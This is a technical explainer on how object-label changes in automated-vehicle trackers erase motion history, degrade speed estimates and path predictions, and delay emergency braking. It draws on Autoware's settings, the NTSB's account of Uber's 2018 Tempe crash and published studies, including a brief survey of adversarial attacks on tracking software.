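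When matching ignored labels, two accuracy scores for trucks fell by 1.1 and 1.5 points, even though trucks had fewer identity switches. The majority vote may be partly responsible, since it replaces the few correct labels on a mostly mislabeled track with a wrong one. The experiment turned the freer matching and the vote on and off together, so it can't separate their effects.

These results suggest that label rules cause a small share of all broken tracks. But averaging over all objects understates the problem for a person on or beside a bicycle, whose label is much more likely to change than a car's.

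### Autoware's assignment table

Autoware allows matches between some different labels. Its default settings include a list of 64 ones and zeros that form an eight-by-eight table, with a row and a column for each label. A one allows a match between two labels and a zero forbids it. The labels follow the numbering in ROS's *ObjectClassification*: unknown, car, truck, bus, trailer, motorcycle, bicycle, pedestrian. With the labels in this order, the ones form three blocks.

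| Block | Labels that can match one another | Greatest distance allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown objects | Unknown | 4 m |
| Vehicles | Car, truck, bus, trailer | 2 or 5 m, depending on the labels |
| Smaller road users | Motorcycle, bicycle, pedestrian | 2 or 3 m, depending on the labels |

The table allows 26 of the 64 combinations. It leaves out four other labels in the same numbering (animal, hazard, and objects that a car can drive over or under).

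These blocks allow for the most common confusions. A label can change from car to bus or from pedestrian to bicycle, and a pickup's label can alternate between car and truck, without breaking the match.

In Tempe, however, the labels were "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". If Uber's "other" corresponds to Autoware's "unknown", each label belongs to a different block, and the table would not allow a match at any label change in the NTSB's timeline.

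Even when two labels are allowed to match, the match must also pass size limits. In an earlier version of Autoware's documentation, some pairs involving a pedestrian had a maximum area of 1 square metre, seen from above. A person pushing a bicycle might measure 1.8 by 0.6 metres, or about 1.1 square metres, and could have exceeded that limit. The later defaults are 2 or 2.5 square metres.

Autoware would not necessarily repeat Uber's failure, because it has separate rules for tracks that overlap. The table decides only whether a detection may join a particular track. When it forbids a match, the old track continues on prediction alone beside a new one. If both tracks have known labels and their overlap is at least 10 per cent of their combined area, Autoware removes the younger track. If one track's label is unknown, Autoware removes that track, even when the overlap is only 0.1 per cent.

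The effect would depend on the old and new labels. If the label changed from bicycle to "unknown", the rule would keep the older bicycle track and its history for as long as that track could coast. If it changed from "unknown" to bicycle, the rule would keep the new bicycle track and discard the older record. If it changed from bicycle to car, the rule would keep removing the younger car track until the bicycle track expired or drifted away.

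Autoware's documentation doesn't explain whether the surviving track takes over any positions from the one it replaces. The code may combine them, since the function is called "mergeOverlappedTracker", according to technolojin. A test could settle this by feeding the tracker recorded data of one moving object, changing the object's label from unknown to bicycle, and checking whether the tracker keeps its identity and speed.

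### Attacks that displace or break a track

An attacker can try to break the match on purpose. Fooling the detector in a single frame often achieves little, because the tracker continues a confirmed track through the gap. Jia and colleagues addressed this obstacle in *Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough*, a 2020 conference paper that describes one of the earliest attacks on multi-object tracking software. *Adversarial Tracking* (2026), which examines attacks on the image sensors of automated vehicles, dates the first such attack to 2019.

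Such attacks can exploit the tracker's predictions. If false detections pull a track slightly away from an object, the tracker treats the shift as movement and predicts more of it. The object's real detections may then be too far from the predicted position to match. The old track continues in the wrong direction, and the object has no track until a new one starts, much as it would after a forbidden label change.

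*Adversarial Tracking* describes one attack that makes software treat an object as background and another that makes it mislabel the object. In a tracker that requires labels to match, a wrong label could be enough to separate an object from its history, even if the object's measured position remained accurate.

Removing labels from the matching step wouldn't remove the threat. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) describes an attack in which an object moves along a path that makes the tracker transfer an identity from one object to another. The attack works because the tracker relies on predicted positions, and it would rely on them more if it ignored labels.

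Learned trackers are vulnerable too. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) tests attacks on MOTR, the network with "track queries", and on similar trackers, using videos of crowds of about 150 people at a time. One attack barely changed MOTR's score for detecting people, which fell from 40.6 to 39.7 out of 100, but cut its score for linking each person's detections into a history from 75.9 to 42.2.

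The same attack did less damage to a newer version, MOTRv2, whose linking score fell from 80.7 to 70.7. Another attack from the same paper reduced that score to 36.6 and also caused a large drop in detection. An older attack on detectors did almost exactly as much harm, so the weakness is not limited to the newest methods.

*Adversarial Tracking* suggests that a system might defend against attacks by looking for detections that don't fit the preceding frames. A sudden change of label would be weak evidence of an attack, because ordinary detectors change labels without any interference. A sudden jump in position would be more suspicious, but a tracker can recognise one only if it still has the object's earlier positions.

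## Estimating speed again and predicting a path from the label

After a label change separates an object from its earlier positions, the software has to estimate the object's speed again from new ones. This takes time because every measured position contains some error. Until the estimate is usable, the predictor has to rely mostly on the label.

### Why a few positions give a poor speed

A single position is compatible with any speed. With two positions, x₁ and x₂, the software can divide the distance between them by the time step Δt:

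v = (x₂ − x₁) / Δt

When a system estimates speed from two positions, dividing by a short time step magnifies the position errors. Suppose the system processes ten frames a second, a person walks at 1.4 metres per second, and each position has a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.2 metres. The person moves only 0.14 metres between frames, less than the error in one position. The errors in the two positions combine to √2 × 0.2 = 0.28 metres, and dividing by 0.1 seconds gives a speed error of 2.8 metres per second, twice the walking speed.

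Extra positions reduce this error, partly because their own errors tend to cancel. If the software fits a straight line through n evenly spaced positions, each with a typical error of σ, the typical error in the speed is:

(σ / Δt) × √(12 / (n(n² − 1)))

| Positions | Time covered | Typical speed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | speed unknown |
| 2 | 0.1 s | 2.8 m/s |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 1.4 m/s |
| 4 | 0.3 s | 0.89 m/s |
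| 5 | 0.4 s | 0.63 m/s |
| 11 | 1.0 s | 0.19 m/s |

If the errors follow a normal distribution, an estimate from two positions reverses the walker's direction about three times in ten. With five positions, this happens about one time in 75.

Acceleration is even harder to estimate, because the position error is divided by the square of the time step. Gadzhiev and Morochko (2026), in *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency*, measured the effect using Argoverse 2, a public collection of about 250,000 short driving recordings. They predicted six seconds of movement by assuming constant acceleration, calculated from the last three positions. The average error was 10.24 metres when those positions were a tenth of a second apart and 5.98 metres when they were a second apart.

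### The Kalman filter

A Kalman filter condenses the history into a few numbers, so the tracker doesn't have to store every position and refit the line in each frame. For movement in one dimension, these numbers are the position x, the speed v and three measures of uncertainty. P is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the position, V is the variance of the speed, and C describes how the errors in the two are linked.

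In the predict step, the filter moves the object forward by one time step. A prime marks a predicted value:

x′ = x + vΔt

v′ = v

P′ = P + 2CΔt + VΔt²

C′ = C + VΔt

V′ = V + Q

Q allows for the object speeding up or slowing down between frames. With no new measurement, the uncertainty keeps growing, so a coasting track becomes less reliable.

In the update step, the filter compares its prediction with a new measured position z, whose error has variance R. It calculates two weights:

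K = P′ / (P′ + R)

L = C′ / (P′ + R)

It then uses them to correct both estimates:

x = x′ + K(z − x′)

v = v′ + L(z − x′)

The uncertainties shrink to P = (1 − K)P′, C = (1 − K)C′ and V = V′ − LC′.

K lies between 0 and 1. When the prediction is much less certain than the measurement, K is close to 1 and the measured position almost replaces the predicted one. L corrects the speed, even though the sensor measured only a position, because a person who is further along than predicted has probably been walking faster than estimated.

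The weights are only as good as the values of R and Q. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists "measurements with honest uncertainties" among the things a reliable tracker needs. Autoware uses an extended Kalman filter, which can handle curved motion. *Long-Term Human Motion Prediction Using Spatio-Temporal Maps of Dynamics* (2025) uses a simpler method, estimating a walker's current velocity as a weighted average of recent velocities, with the most recent counting most.

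### What a restart does to the estimate

When a tracker starts a new track, the filter takes the track's position from the new detection, so P = R and C = 0. The filter also needs a starting speed, which designers can set to zero with a very large uncertainty, such as 10 metres per second, which makes V = 100.

For the walker, R is 0.2² = 0.04. After one predict step, P′ = 1.04 and C′ = 10, so L = 10 / 1.08 = 9.3. If the next measurement correctly places the walker 0.14 metres further on, the estimated speed jumps from 0 to 1.3 metres per second. If that measurement falls 20 centimetres short, the estimate is −0.56 metres per second, as if the person were walking backwards. In a track with a second of history and Q set to zero, L is only about 0.38, so the same 20-centimetre error would change the estimated speed by 0.08 metres per second.

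The starting uncertainty matters as much as the starting speed. The table compares the wide setting with a narrow one of 1 metre per second. Each entry shows the average estimate over many runs, followed by the filter's own uncertainty. Q is again zero.

| Positions since the restart | Wide start | Narrow start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ± 10 m/s | 0 ± 1 m/s |
| 2 | 1.30 ± 2.7 m/s | 0.16 ± 0.94 m/s |
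| 3 | 1.37 ± 1.4 m/s | 0.47 ± 0.82 m/s |
| 4 | 1.39 ± 0.89 m/s | 0.78 ± 0.67 m/s |
| 5 | 1.39 ± 0.63 m/s | 1.00 ± 0.53 m/s |
| 11 | 1.40 ± 0.19 m/s | 1.35 ± 0.19 m/s |

The narrow start gives steadier speed estimates, but they are too low because the filter weights the initial zero like a real measurement, when it was only a placeholder. After two positions, the filter estimates that a person crossing the road is almost standing still.

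### Waiting for the label to settle

Suppose every label change causes a restart, and the predictor needs five positions before it can use the speed. The frame with the new label supplies the first position, so four more frames must follow without another change. Let p be the chance that the label changes in any one frame.

Four unchanged frames in a row have a probability of (1 − p)⁴, so the tracker needs 1/(1 − p)⁴ attempts on average. An attempt ends after four frames or at the next label change, whichever comes first, and lasts (1 − (1 − p)⁴)/p frames on average. Multiplying the two gives the expected wait in frames:

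((1 − p)⁻⁴ − 1) / p

At ten frames a second, and with the car travelling at 45 mph (20.1 metres per second), the results are:

| Chance of a label change per frame | Average wait | Distance the car travels | Share of frames with a usable speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.4 s | 8 m | almost all |
| 0.1 | 0.5 s | 11 m | 66% |
| 0.2 | 0.7 s | 14 m | 41% |
| 0.4 | 1.7 s | 34 m | 13% |

The last column is there because the wait can begin again. Even after the speed becomes usable, the next label change removes it.

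The calculation assumes that label changes are independent, that the detector never misses the object, and that the car keeps a constant speed. Real label changes can come in bursts, as they did in Tempe, so the average may hide long stretches with no usable speed. The cut-off at five positions is also artificial, since a predictor could use a rough speed from fewer positions and widen its forecast to allow for the error.

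The result depends heavily on how noisy the positions are. If the typical position error were 5 centimetres, two positions would give a speed error of 0.7 metres per second, nearly as small as the error from five positions in the example. The tracker would then need only one unchanged frame. Even at p = 0.4, the average wait would be 0.17 seconds, or about 3 metres of travel. A history reset therefore does the most harm when an object is far away or partly hidden, which is also when its label is most likely to be unstable.

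### Combining observed motion with a goal

A good speed estimate describes how an object is moving now, but predicting its path also requires an assumption about how long that motion will continue. The simplest assumption is constant velocity. Adding a goal shifts the predicted path towards what objects with that label usually do.

De Almeida, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Prediction for Heterogeneous Agents*, give a formula for this. For each type of road user, their method builds a map of the speeds and directions typical of each place. At every step of the forecast, it draws a typical velocity from the map and blends it with the previous one:

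new heading = old heading + K × (typical heading − old heading)

K = e^(−βd²)

Here K is a blending weight, separate from the Kalman filter's K, and d is the difference between the two headings. The method blends speed in the same way. The further the typical value is from the current one, the less it counts. A designer sets β, and a low β favours the class's usual behaviour over the observed motion.

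Suppose the software has labelled a pedestrian as a bicycle, and bicycles at that spot ride along the lane. The pedestrian is crossing at a right angle to the lane, so d is 90 degrees, or 1.57 radians. With β = 3, K is 0.0006 and the predicted path continues across the road. With β = 0.1, K is 0.78 and the path turns to follow the lane within two steps.

In the middle case, β = 1, the first step turns the path only 8 degrees towards the lane. Each later step starts from the heading already predicted, so the remaining difference shrinks and the label's pull grows stronger. After five steps, the forecast is within 12 degrees of the lane. A rule that initially favours the measured motion can therefore end up replacing it. In Tempe, Uber's lane-following goal also outweighed a second of sideways movement.

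De Almeida and colleagues found that adding labels made forecasts more accurate in most of their tests, which used recordings of people in a mock industrial space and drone footage of mixed traffic. A system that discards labels would lose this benefit. But the label must be right for the system to benefit, because a wrong label makes it use the wrong map.

In some designs, a wrong label also selects a different predictor. The survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes systems that first classify a road user and then forecast its path with a module for that type. When the label changes, the system switches modules, and designers have to make sure the new module receives the object's earlier positions.

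### Unknown is different from zero

When an object's label comes with no goal, the predictor should still be able to use the object's observed motion. Uber's software gave objects labelled "other" no goal and also disregarded their observed motion. The NTSB explains that their general direction of travel would have been unknown, and that the software did not consider them possible obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path.

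The system had thus turned missing knowledge about the object's intentions into a definite forecast that it would stay put. A better default would have been to assume that the object would continue at its measured velocity, which works well for pedestrians. Gadzhiev and Morochko compared this method with a neural network that used the past five seconds of positions but no map. For the 1,589 pedestrians in their test, the network's average error was 7.6 per cent higher than that of the constant-velocity method, which calculated velocity from the last two positions and was off by less than 0.8 metres on average over the next six seconds. The network was clearly better for vehicles, perhaps because they made up 92 per cent of the recordings.

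The same confusion can arise with speed. A parked car may have an estimated speed of zero, give or take 0.1 metres per second, so in three seconds it will be within about 0.3 metres of its present position. An object that the software has only just detected may also have an estimated speed of zero, but give or take 10 metres per second, so it could be 30 metres away by then. If the tracker passes on only the zero, the two look identical. Many message formats also turn a missing number into zero by default. To prevent this confusion, the record needs either the uncertainty or an explicit marker that the speed is missing.

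Autoware's tracker estimates the speed of unknown objects by default, but a separate default setting stops it from exporting that speed, so later modules may lack it. A plausible reason for this setting is that unknown detections include spray and smoke, whose apparent movement is mostly noise. The setting would also hide the movement of a pedestrian whom the detector had failed to recognise.

Gadzhiev and Morochko also tested what happens when missing data makes an object appear to stand still. They took a network trained on ten positions a second and gave it only two a second. When they filled the gaps with evenly spaced intermediate positions, the average error was 3.47 metres. When they repeated the last known position instead, it rose to 14.89 metres. Repeating positions gave the network a series of zero movements followed by one jump about five times the usual size. The jumps may have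 added as much error as the zeros, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a false zero, but it does show how badly a predictor can perform when its input represents missing data as an object at rest.

Brief gaps do much less harm. In *ADPerf*, Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025) also repeated an object's previous values whenever a slow detector would have dropped a frame. This changed the predicted paths by an average of at most 0.24 metres. The detector never lost more than two frames in a row, so the predictor still had enough real movement data to work from.

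### How learned predictors respond to short or broken tracks

Two recent studies on Argoverse 2 reduced the history available to the same two learned predictors, QCNet and DeMo. Both predictors normally use five seconds of history and a map to produce six possible paths over the next six seconds. *HiMAP* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removed the identities that link an object's detections between frames. *Recover to Predict* (Zhou, Qi and colleagues, 2026) kept the identities but shortened the history to one second. The table gives the distance between the object's true final position and the end of the closest of the six paths.

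| Study | Predictor | Full history | Reduced history | Reduced history, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | QCNet | 1.29 m | 3.23 m (no identities) | 1.49 m |
| Xu and colleagues | DeMo | 1.17 m | 3.16 m (no identities) | – |
| Zhou and colleagues | QCNet | 1.25 m | 1.53 m (one second) | 1.29 m |
| Zhou and colleagues | DeMo | 1.28 m | 1.53 m (one second) | 1.32 m |

The studies used different parts of the collection, so small differences between their results mean little. The large differences suggest that the first second of history helps prediction far more than the next four. Without identities, the share of cases in which all six of QCNet's predicted paths ended more than 2 metres from the true endpoint rose from 16 to 52 per cent.

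Retraining the predictors on reduced histories recovered between 84 and 90 per cent of the lost accuracy, so much of the loss came from giving them a kind of input that was missing from their training data. A developer whose tracker sometimes resets could reduce the loss by including resets in the training data.

Closest-of-six errors understate the error a planner would face, because the closest path can only be identified afterwards. Removing identities raised the final error of QCNet's single most likely path from 4.30 to 11.59 metres, and it was still 5.16 metres after retraining. Xu and colleagues left each object's current velocity in the data, but a real restart of the tracker would remove that too, so the loss of accuracy could be larger.

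Their own system, HiMAP, works without identities. It stores which parts of the map were occupied in each past frame, then searches backwards from an object's current state to reconstruct its path. The closest of its predicted paths ended 1.33 metres from the vehicle's actual position. After a break in tracking, QCNet needed 1.3 to 1.4 seconds of new history to become more accurate than HiMAP. Vehicles in the recordings travelled 10.7 metres on average in that time, and fast ones more than 30 metres. The recovery takes over three times as long as the 0.4 seconds in the walking example, probably because a six-second forecast for a vehicle depends on whether it has been braking or turning, as well as on its current speed.

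Other methods try to fill in a missing past. The system by Zhou and colleagues learns to extend a short history backwards in stages. When DeMo had one second of history, the system reduced its error to 1.18 metres. *Diffusion^2* (2025) predicts pedestrians' paths from just two frames by inferring their earlier positions and estimating how uncertain those are. *TaPD* (2026) cautions that extremely short histories have an "intrinsic information deficit". These methods suit an object that has just come into view. After a label change, the software has already measured the earlier positions, so it is better to use them than to reconstruct them.

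A system can keep old positions without giving them all equal weight. When Gadzhiev and Morochko predicted vehicles' paths from each vehicle's mean velocity over the previous five seconds, the average error was 8.35 metres, compared with 4.65 metres when they used only the last two positions. Vehicles brake and accelerate, so an old speed can be misleading. Their network could learn how to weigh old and new positions, and its average error fell from 3.62 metres with the last five positions to 3.11 metres with the last fifty.

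That is a modest difference, and the recorded positions were probably much cleaner than a live tracker's output. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) tested three pedestrian predictors on real tracker output from two sets of surveillance video. It compared predictors trained on clean paths, the same predictors with a Kalman filter smoothing their input, and versions trained on paths with simulated tracking errors to match the forecasts of a model given the clean paths. The figures are average errors in metres for the best of 20 predicted paths.

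| Video collection | Predictor | Trained on clean paths | With Kalman filtering | Trained on simulated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Town Centre | VISTA | 1.57 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Oxford Town Centre | MART | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Oxford Town Centre | SingularTrajectory | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| VIRAT | VISTA | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| VIRAT | MART | 1.09 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| VIRAT | SingularTrajectory | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.43 |

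Filtering helped in every case, and training on realistic errors helped more. The predictors trained on clean paths were also overconfident. On the Oxford video, the regions VISTA predicted should have contained the pedestrian 95 per cent of the time but did so only 26 per cent of the time. Training on simulated errors raised the figure to 86 per cent. For a planner, overconfidence may be worse than a large average error, because it hides the possibility that the pedestrian will enter the car's path.

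These experiments shortened, broke or blurred the histories but did not switch an object's label halfway through. They therefore measure the harm from losing history, but not the additional effect of a wrong goal. A direct test would give a predictor the same positions twice, once with the correct label and once with a changing one.

Pham and colleagues traced the effects of lost history through a complete driving system, using Autoware in a simulator. The car had to travel 60 metres and change lanes, which it normally did in 30 seconds. When the researchers added four vehicles to the adjacent lane, the detector slowed, and the share of frames that took too long to process rose from 13.8 to 23 per cent. Some objects went undetected for more than a second, so the tracker dropped them. When the detector found them again, they had no past positions, and the predictor gave them poor paths. The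 car had to re-plan so often that it stopped and never completed the lane change, even when it was safe. This was a single demonstration, but it shows that lost history can also make a car stop when it should keep going.

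## How a changed label delays braking

A planner that braked for every possible collision would stop constantly, because predictions are uncertain. Most planners therefore brake only when the estimated risk passes a threshold, and many also require the risk to last for several frames. A changed label can delay braking by moving the object's predicted path away from the car, which lowers the estimated risk, and by restarting the count of risky frames.

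### From a predicted path to a threshold

Engineers often express urgency with two numbers. The brake threat number is the deceleration the car needs to avoid a collision, divided by the deceleration it has available. The time-to-brake is how much longer the car can wait before it must brake at full strength. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) uses both in a backup braking system that runs separately from the main driving software, with an assumed available deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared.

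In the walking example, the car travels at 15 metres per second and must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared to stop within 45 metres, so the threat number is 2.5 / 7.5 = 0.33. Full braking would stop the car in 15 metres, so it can wait another 2 seconds before braking. With 20 metres left, the threat number is 0.75 and the car can wait only a third of a second.

The threat number and the time-to-brake both depend on the predicted path. When the system designed by Pan and colleagues predicts no collision, it sets the threat number to zero and the time-to-brake to infinity. If a new label makes the predictor expect the person to stand still beside the car's path, the calculated urgency disappears, even though the car is closer than it was a frame earlier.

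Some driver-assistance systems also delay braking while the driver could still steer around the obstacle. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) lists this as one reason automatic braking can start too late to avoid a crash.

### A counter that returns to zero

A single bad frame can push the risk over the threshold, so many systems count how long a hazard lasts before they act. For example, Openpilot, a driver-assistance program for ordinary cars, warns of a forward collision only when its count of predicted crashes exceeds two (*Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.longitudinal_planner*). A programmer explains in a comment that the counter is needed only "because radar is glitchy".

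The backup system by Pan and colleagues issues most braking commands only after two or three consecutive lidar scans, taken at ten scans a second, pass a test. It stores each count under one track's identifier and resets the count to zero when a scan fails.

Suppose a planner brakes once a person's predicted path has entered the car's strip for three frames in a row. The person walks steadily towards the strip, but the label changes twice. After each change, the predictor ignores the person's earlier positions for one frame and treats the person as stationary.

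| Frame | Label | Predicted path | Count | Count if the predictor keeps the history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pedestrian | Into the car's strip | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Pedestrian | Into the car's strip | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the strip | 0 | 3: brake |
| 4 | Bicycle | Into the car's strip | 1 | – |
| 5 | Bicycle | Into the car's strip | 2 | – |
| 6 | Pedestrian | Stationary, outside the strip | 0 | – |
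| 7 | Pedestrian | Into the car's strip | 1 | – |
| 8 | Pedestrian | Into the car's strip | 2 | – |
| 9 | Pedestrian | Into the car's strip | 3: brake | – |

The prediction is wrong in only two frames out of nine, but braking starts six frames late. At ten frames a second and 45 mph, the car travels 12 metres during that delay. If each frame had a 40 per cent chance of breaking the sequence, it would take nine frames on average to get three good ones in a row.

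Here the track survives and only its predicted path changes. If the tracker replaces the track, the count stays with the old identifier and the new track starts at zero. The delay may then be longer, because the new track also needs time to produce a usable speed estimate. Openpilot keeps one counter for the whole planner, so a new track doesn't necessarily reset it.

In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) measured a similar delay in a driving simulator. They made the vehicle ahead vanish from the lidar detections for more than 0.4 seconds. When it reappeared, the emergency braking system treated it as a new object and restarted its hazard estimate. Braking started 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3 per cent of the highway runs ended in a collision, while normal runs had no collisions. The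 experiment removed detections rather than changing labels, so part of the delay came from the gap in detection.

Autoware reduces the danger by storing past decisions. Autoware Foundation's *Run Out* describes its module for objects moving towards the car's path. The module must predict a collision for 0.1 seconds before the car slows and for 0.5 seconds before it stops. By default the module considers only pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles, but once it has predicted a collision with an object, it keeps considering that object even if the label changes. This protection works only while the system recognises the object as the same one, because the module stores its decisions separately for each object. A new label can also change the object's predicted path and so interrupt the 0.5 seconds of predicted collision needed for a stop.

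A short confirmation delay has little effect on braking when the car has plenty of room. At 45 mph and 60 metres from a hazard, waiting 0.3 seconds raises the deceleration needed for a full stop from 3.4 to 3.7 metres per second squared. At 30 metres, the same wait raises it from 6.7 to 8.4. If label changes have already used up the early seconds, confirmation begins when the car has little room left to stop.

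### Uber's rules for an emergency

Uber's 2018 software had a fixed wait of one second. It classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required either of two things, according to the NTSB:

- braking harder than 7 metres per second squared
- jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, above 5 metres per second cubed.

The software then began action suppression. For one second, or until the operator took control, it held back planned braking while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. It did not alert the operator when this delay began.

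If the hazard remained after the second had passed and braking within both limits could prevent the collision, the software braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and started to slow the car gradually. It did not apply maximum braking to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

Together, these rules made emergency braking unlikely. An emergency was by definition a situation that the permitted braking could not resolve, and a second later the car was closer to the hazard. The permitted braking could then be enough only if the situation had eased, for example because a vehicle ahead had sped up. The SUV could also brake harder than the limit allowed. Tempe police calculated that it could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g in the crash area, or about 9 metres per second squared.

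Removing action suppression alone would have changed little in Tempe. When the software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer avoid the collision within its limits. Without suppression, it would have sounded its alert and begun to slow gently one second sooner, leaving a distracted operator very little time to react. It would have braked hard at that point only if it had also been allowed to do so when braking could not prevent a crash.

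The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned motion may be reasonable in a system that is expected to make errors. But it concluded that the rule against emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable increased the risks of testing on public roads.

Uber later changed both rules. It shortened the suppression period while testing the effect, then removed it. It also allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. The NTSB lists no change to the limit of 7 metres per second squared.

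### The last moment for a full stop

A simplified calculation, not part of the NTSB's findings, gives the latest time at which Uber's software could have begun braking and still stopped the SUV before it reached the pedestrian. It assumes that the SUV held a steady 20.1 metres per second (45 mph) until then and that the brakes responded immediately.

At a constant deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is:

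20.1² / (2 × 7) = 28.9 m

But with jerk limited to 5 metres per second cubed, braking takes 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. During that time the car loses only ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 metres per second of speed, and it travels:

20.1 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³) / 6 = 25.9 m

It then has to stop from 15.2 metres per second:

15.2² / (2 × 7) = 16.5 m

The total is about 42 metres, which the SUV covered in 2.1 seconds at its original speed, so the last moment for a full stop within the limits was about 2.1 seconds before impact. At that moment the label was "bicycle" and the predicted path ran along the next lane, so the software predicted no collision. It detected the emergency 0.9 seconds later.

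The SUV was actually already slowing for its turn, but this changes the result by only about a tenth of a second. The table shows the same calculation for other starting times. Both columns of impact speeds assume a maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared.

| Braking begins before original impact | Distance left | Impact speed with the 2018 jerk limit (5 m/s³) | Impact speed with the later jerk limit (20 m/s³) |
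|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 50 m | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 2.0 s | 40 m | 12 mph | Stops in time |
| 1.5 s | 30 m | 29 mph | 12 mph |
| 1.2 s | 24 m | 36 mph | 24 mph |
| 0.2 s | 4 m | 45 mph | 44 mph |

The jerk limit mattered almost as much as the wait. With the later limit, the SUV could have stopped in about 32 metres, so it could have started braking as late as 1.6 seconds before impact and still stopped in time. Braking from 1.2 seconds would have been too late to prevent the crash, but under the later limit it would have cut the impact speed by almost half, as the table shows.

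A car can also avoid a pedestrian without stopping completely, because slowing down gives the pedestrian more time to cross. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off, with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. The NTSB reports that the simulated SUV avoided her in 17 variations, because she had time to move out of its way, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so real results might have been worse.

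### What false alarms cost

Uber told investigators that it introduced action suppression because false alarms might make the car perform unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. If the car brakes suddenly, a driver following close behind may not be able to stop in time. In about 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test vehicles were in 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed needless braking, but they gave Uber a reason to worry about sudden stops.

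In May 2026 Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles because their emergency braking could react too early. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, Hyundai had received 376 reports about the system, including four that described rear-end crashes, with four alleged injuries.

The robotaxi company Zoox recalled its software in March 2025 because it could wrongly predict a collision and brake unnecessarily hard. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) found that vehicles in Zoox's fleet of only 258 had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries.

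In a third case, about 250,000 Daimler trucks may brake for objects that aren't there. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) counts 347 reports, including 24 that involve a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a fatality. Daimler said the vast majority of false activations were very brief and slowed the truck by 5 mph. The reports may relate to the defect, but when NHTSA widened its investigation in October 2025, it had not established that the defect caused every crash.

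None of these documents estimates how many crashes the same systems prevented, so they can't show whether the balance was right. They do show why a designer can't simply lower the threshold until the car never brakes late. In *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026), a technical report from a simulated driving competition, an early braking rule triggered at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 front collisions, but also in 29 of 46 runs in which nothing had gone wrong. The competition's scoring didn't penalise a car for being hit from behind, so it rewarded cautious braking that, according to the report, would be a severe hazard on a real road.

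Requiring an obstacle to persist briefly before the car reacts to it can prevent many false alarms. Ganiuly and colleagues inserted a non-existent obstacle into one set of simulated highway runs, and the car made an emergency stop in 41.8 per cent of the runs. In nearly three-quarters of these cases, the obstacle had lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Requiring it to appear in three consecutive frames cut false emergency braking by 63.7 per cent. Ganiuly and colleagues do not report how much later the car then braked for real obstacles.

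Pan and colleagues report that, in simulated crossings at up to 30 km/h (19 mph), their system braked in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions (76 per cent), with a false-positive rate of 1.12 per cent. A system can therefore keep false alarms low with a delay well below Uber's one second, at least at low speed.

After the Tempe crash, Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased once it removed action suppression and made its other changes, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph. With the new jerk limit, a car needs about 11 metres to stop from that speed, compared with 32 metres from 45 mph. At the lower speed, it can leave emergency decisions until objects are close and easier to measure. So Uber's statement doesn't show that the software could have done without the delay at the speed of the crash.

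### Letting caution rise quickly and fall slowly

A consecutive counter treats one good frame as grounds for forgetting every bad one. A planner can instead let its caution rise quickly when it predicts a collision and fall slowly when it doesn't. A simple version uses a score from 0 to 15:

- Each frame with a predicted collision adds 5 points, and each frame without one subtracts 1.
- The car slows gently while the score is at least 5.
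- Firm braking begins when the score reaches 12 and continues until it falls below 10.

If the prediction stays steady, firm braking begins in the third frame, as it does with a three-frame counter. The table shows both rules applied to the earlier example, in which the label changes in frames 3 and 6.

| Frame | Collision predicted | Consecutive count | Caution score | Action based on the score |
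|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 | 5 | Slow gently |
| 2 | Yes | 2 | 10 | Slow gently |
| 3 | No | 0 | 9 | Slow gently |
| 4 | Yes | 1 | 14 | Brake firmly |
| 5 | Yes | 2 | 15 | Brake firmly |
| 6 | No | 0 | 14 | Brake firmly |
| 7 | Yes | 1 | 15 | Brake firmly |
| 8 | Yes | 2 | 15 | Brake firmly |
| 9 | Yes | 3: brake | 15 | Brake firmly |

The label changes now delay firm braking by one frame instead of six, and the car has been slowing since the first frame.

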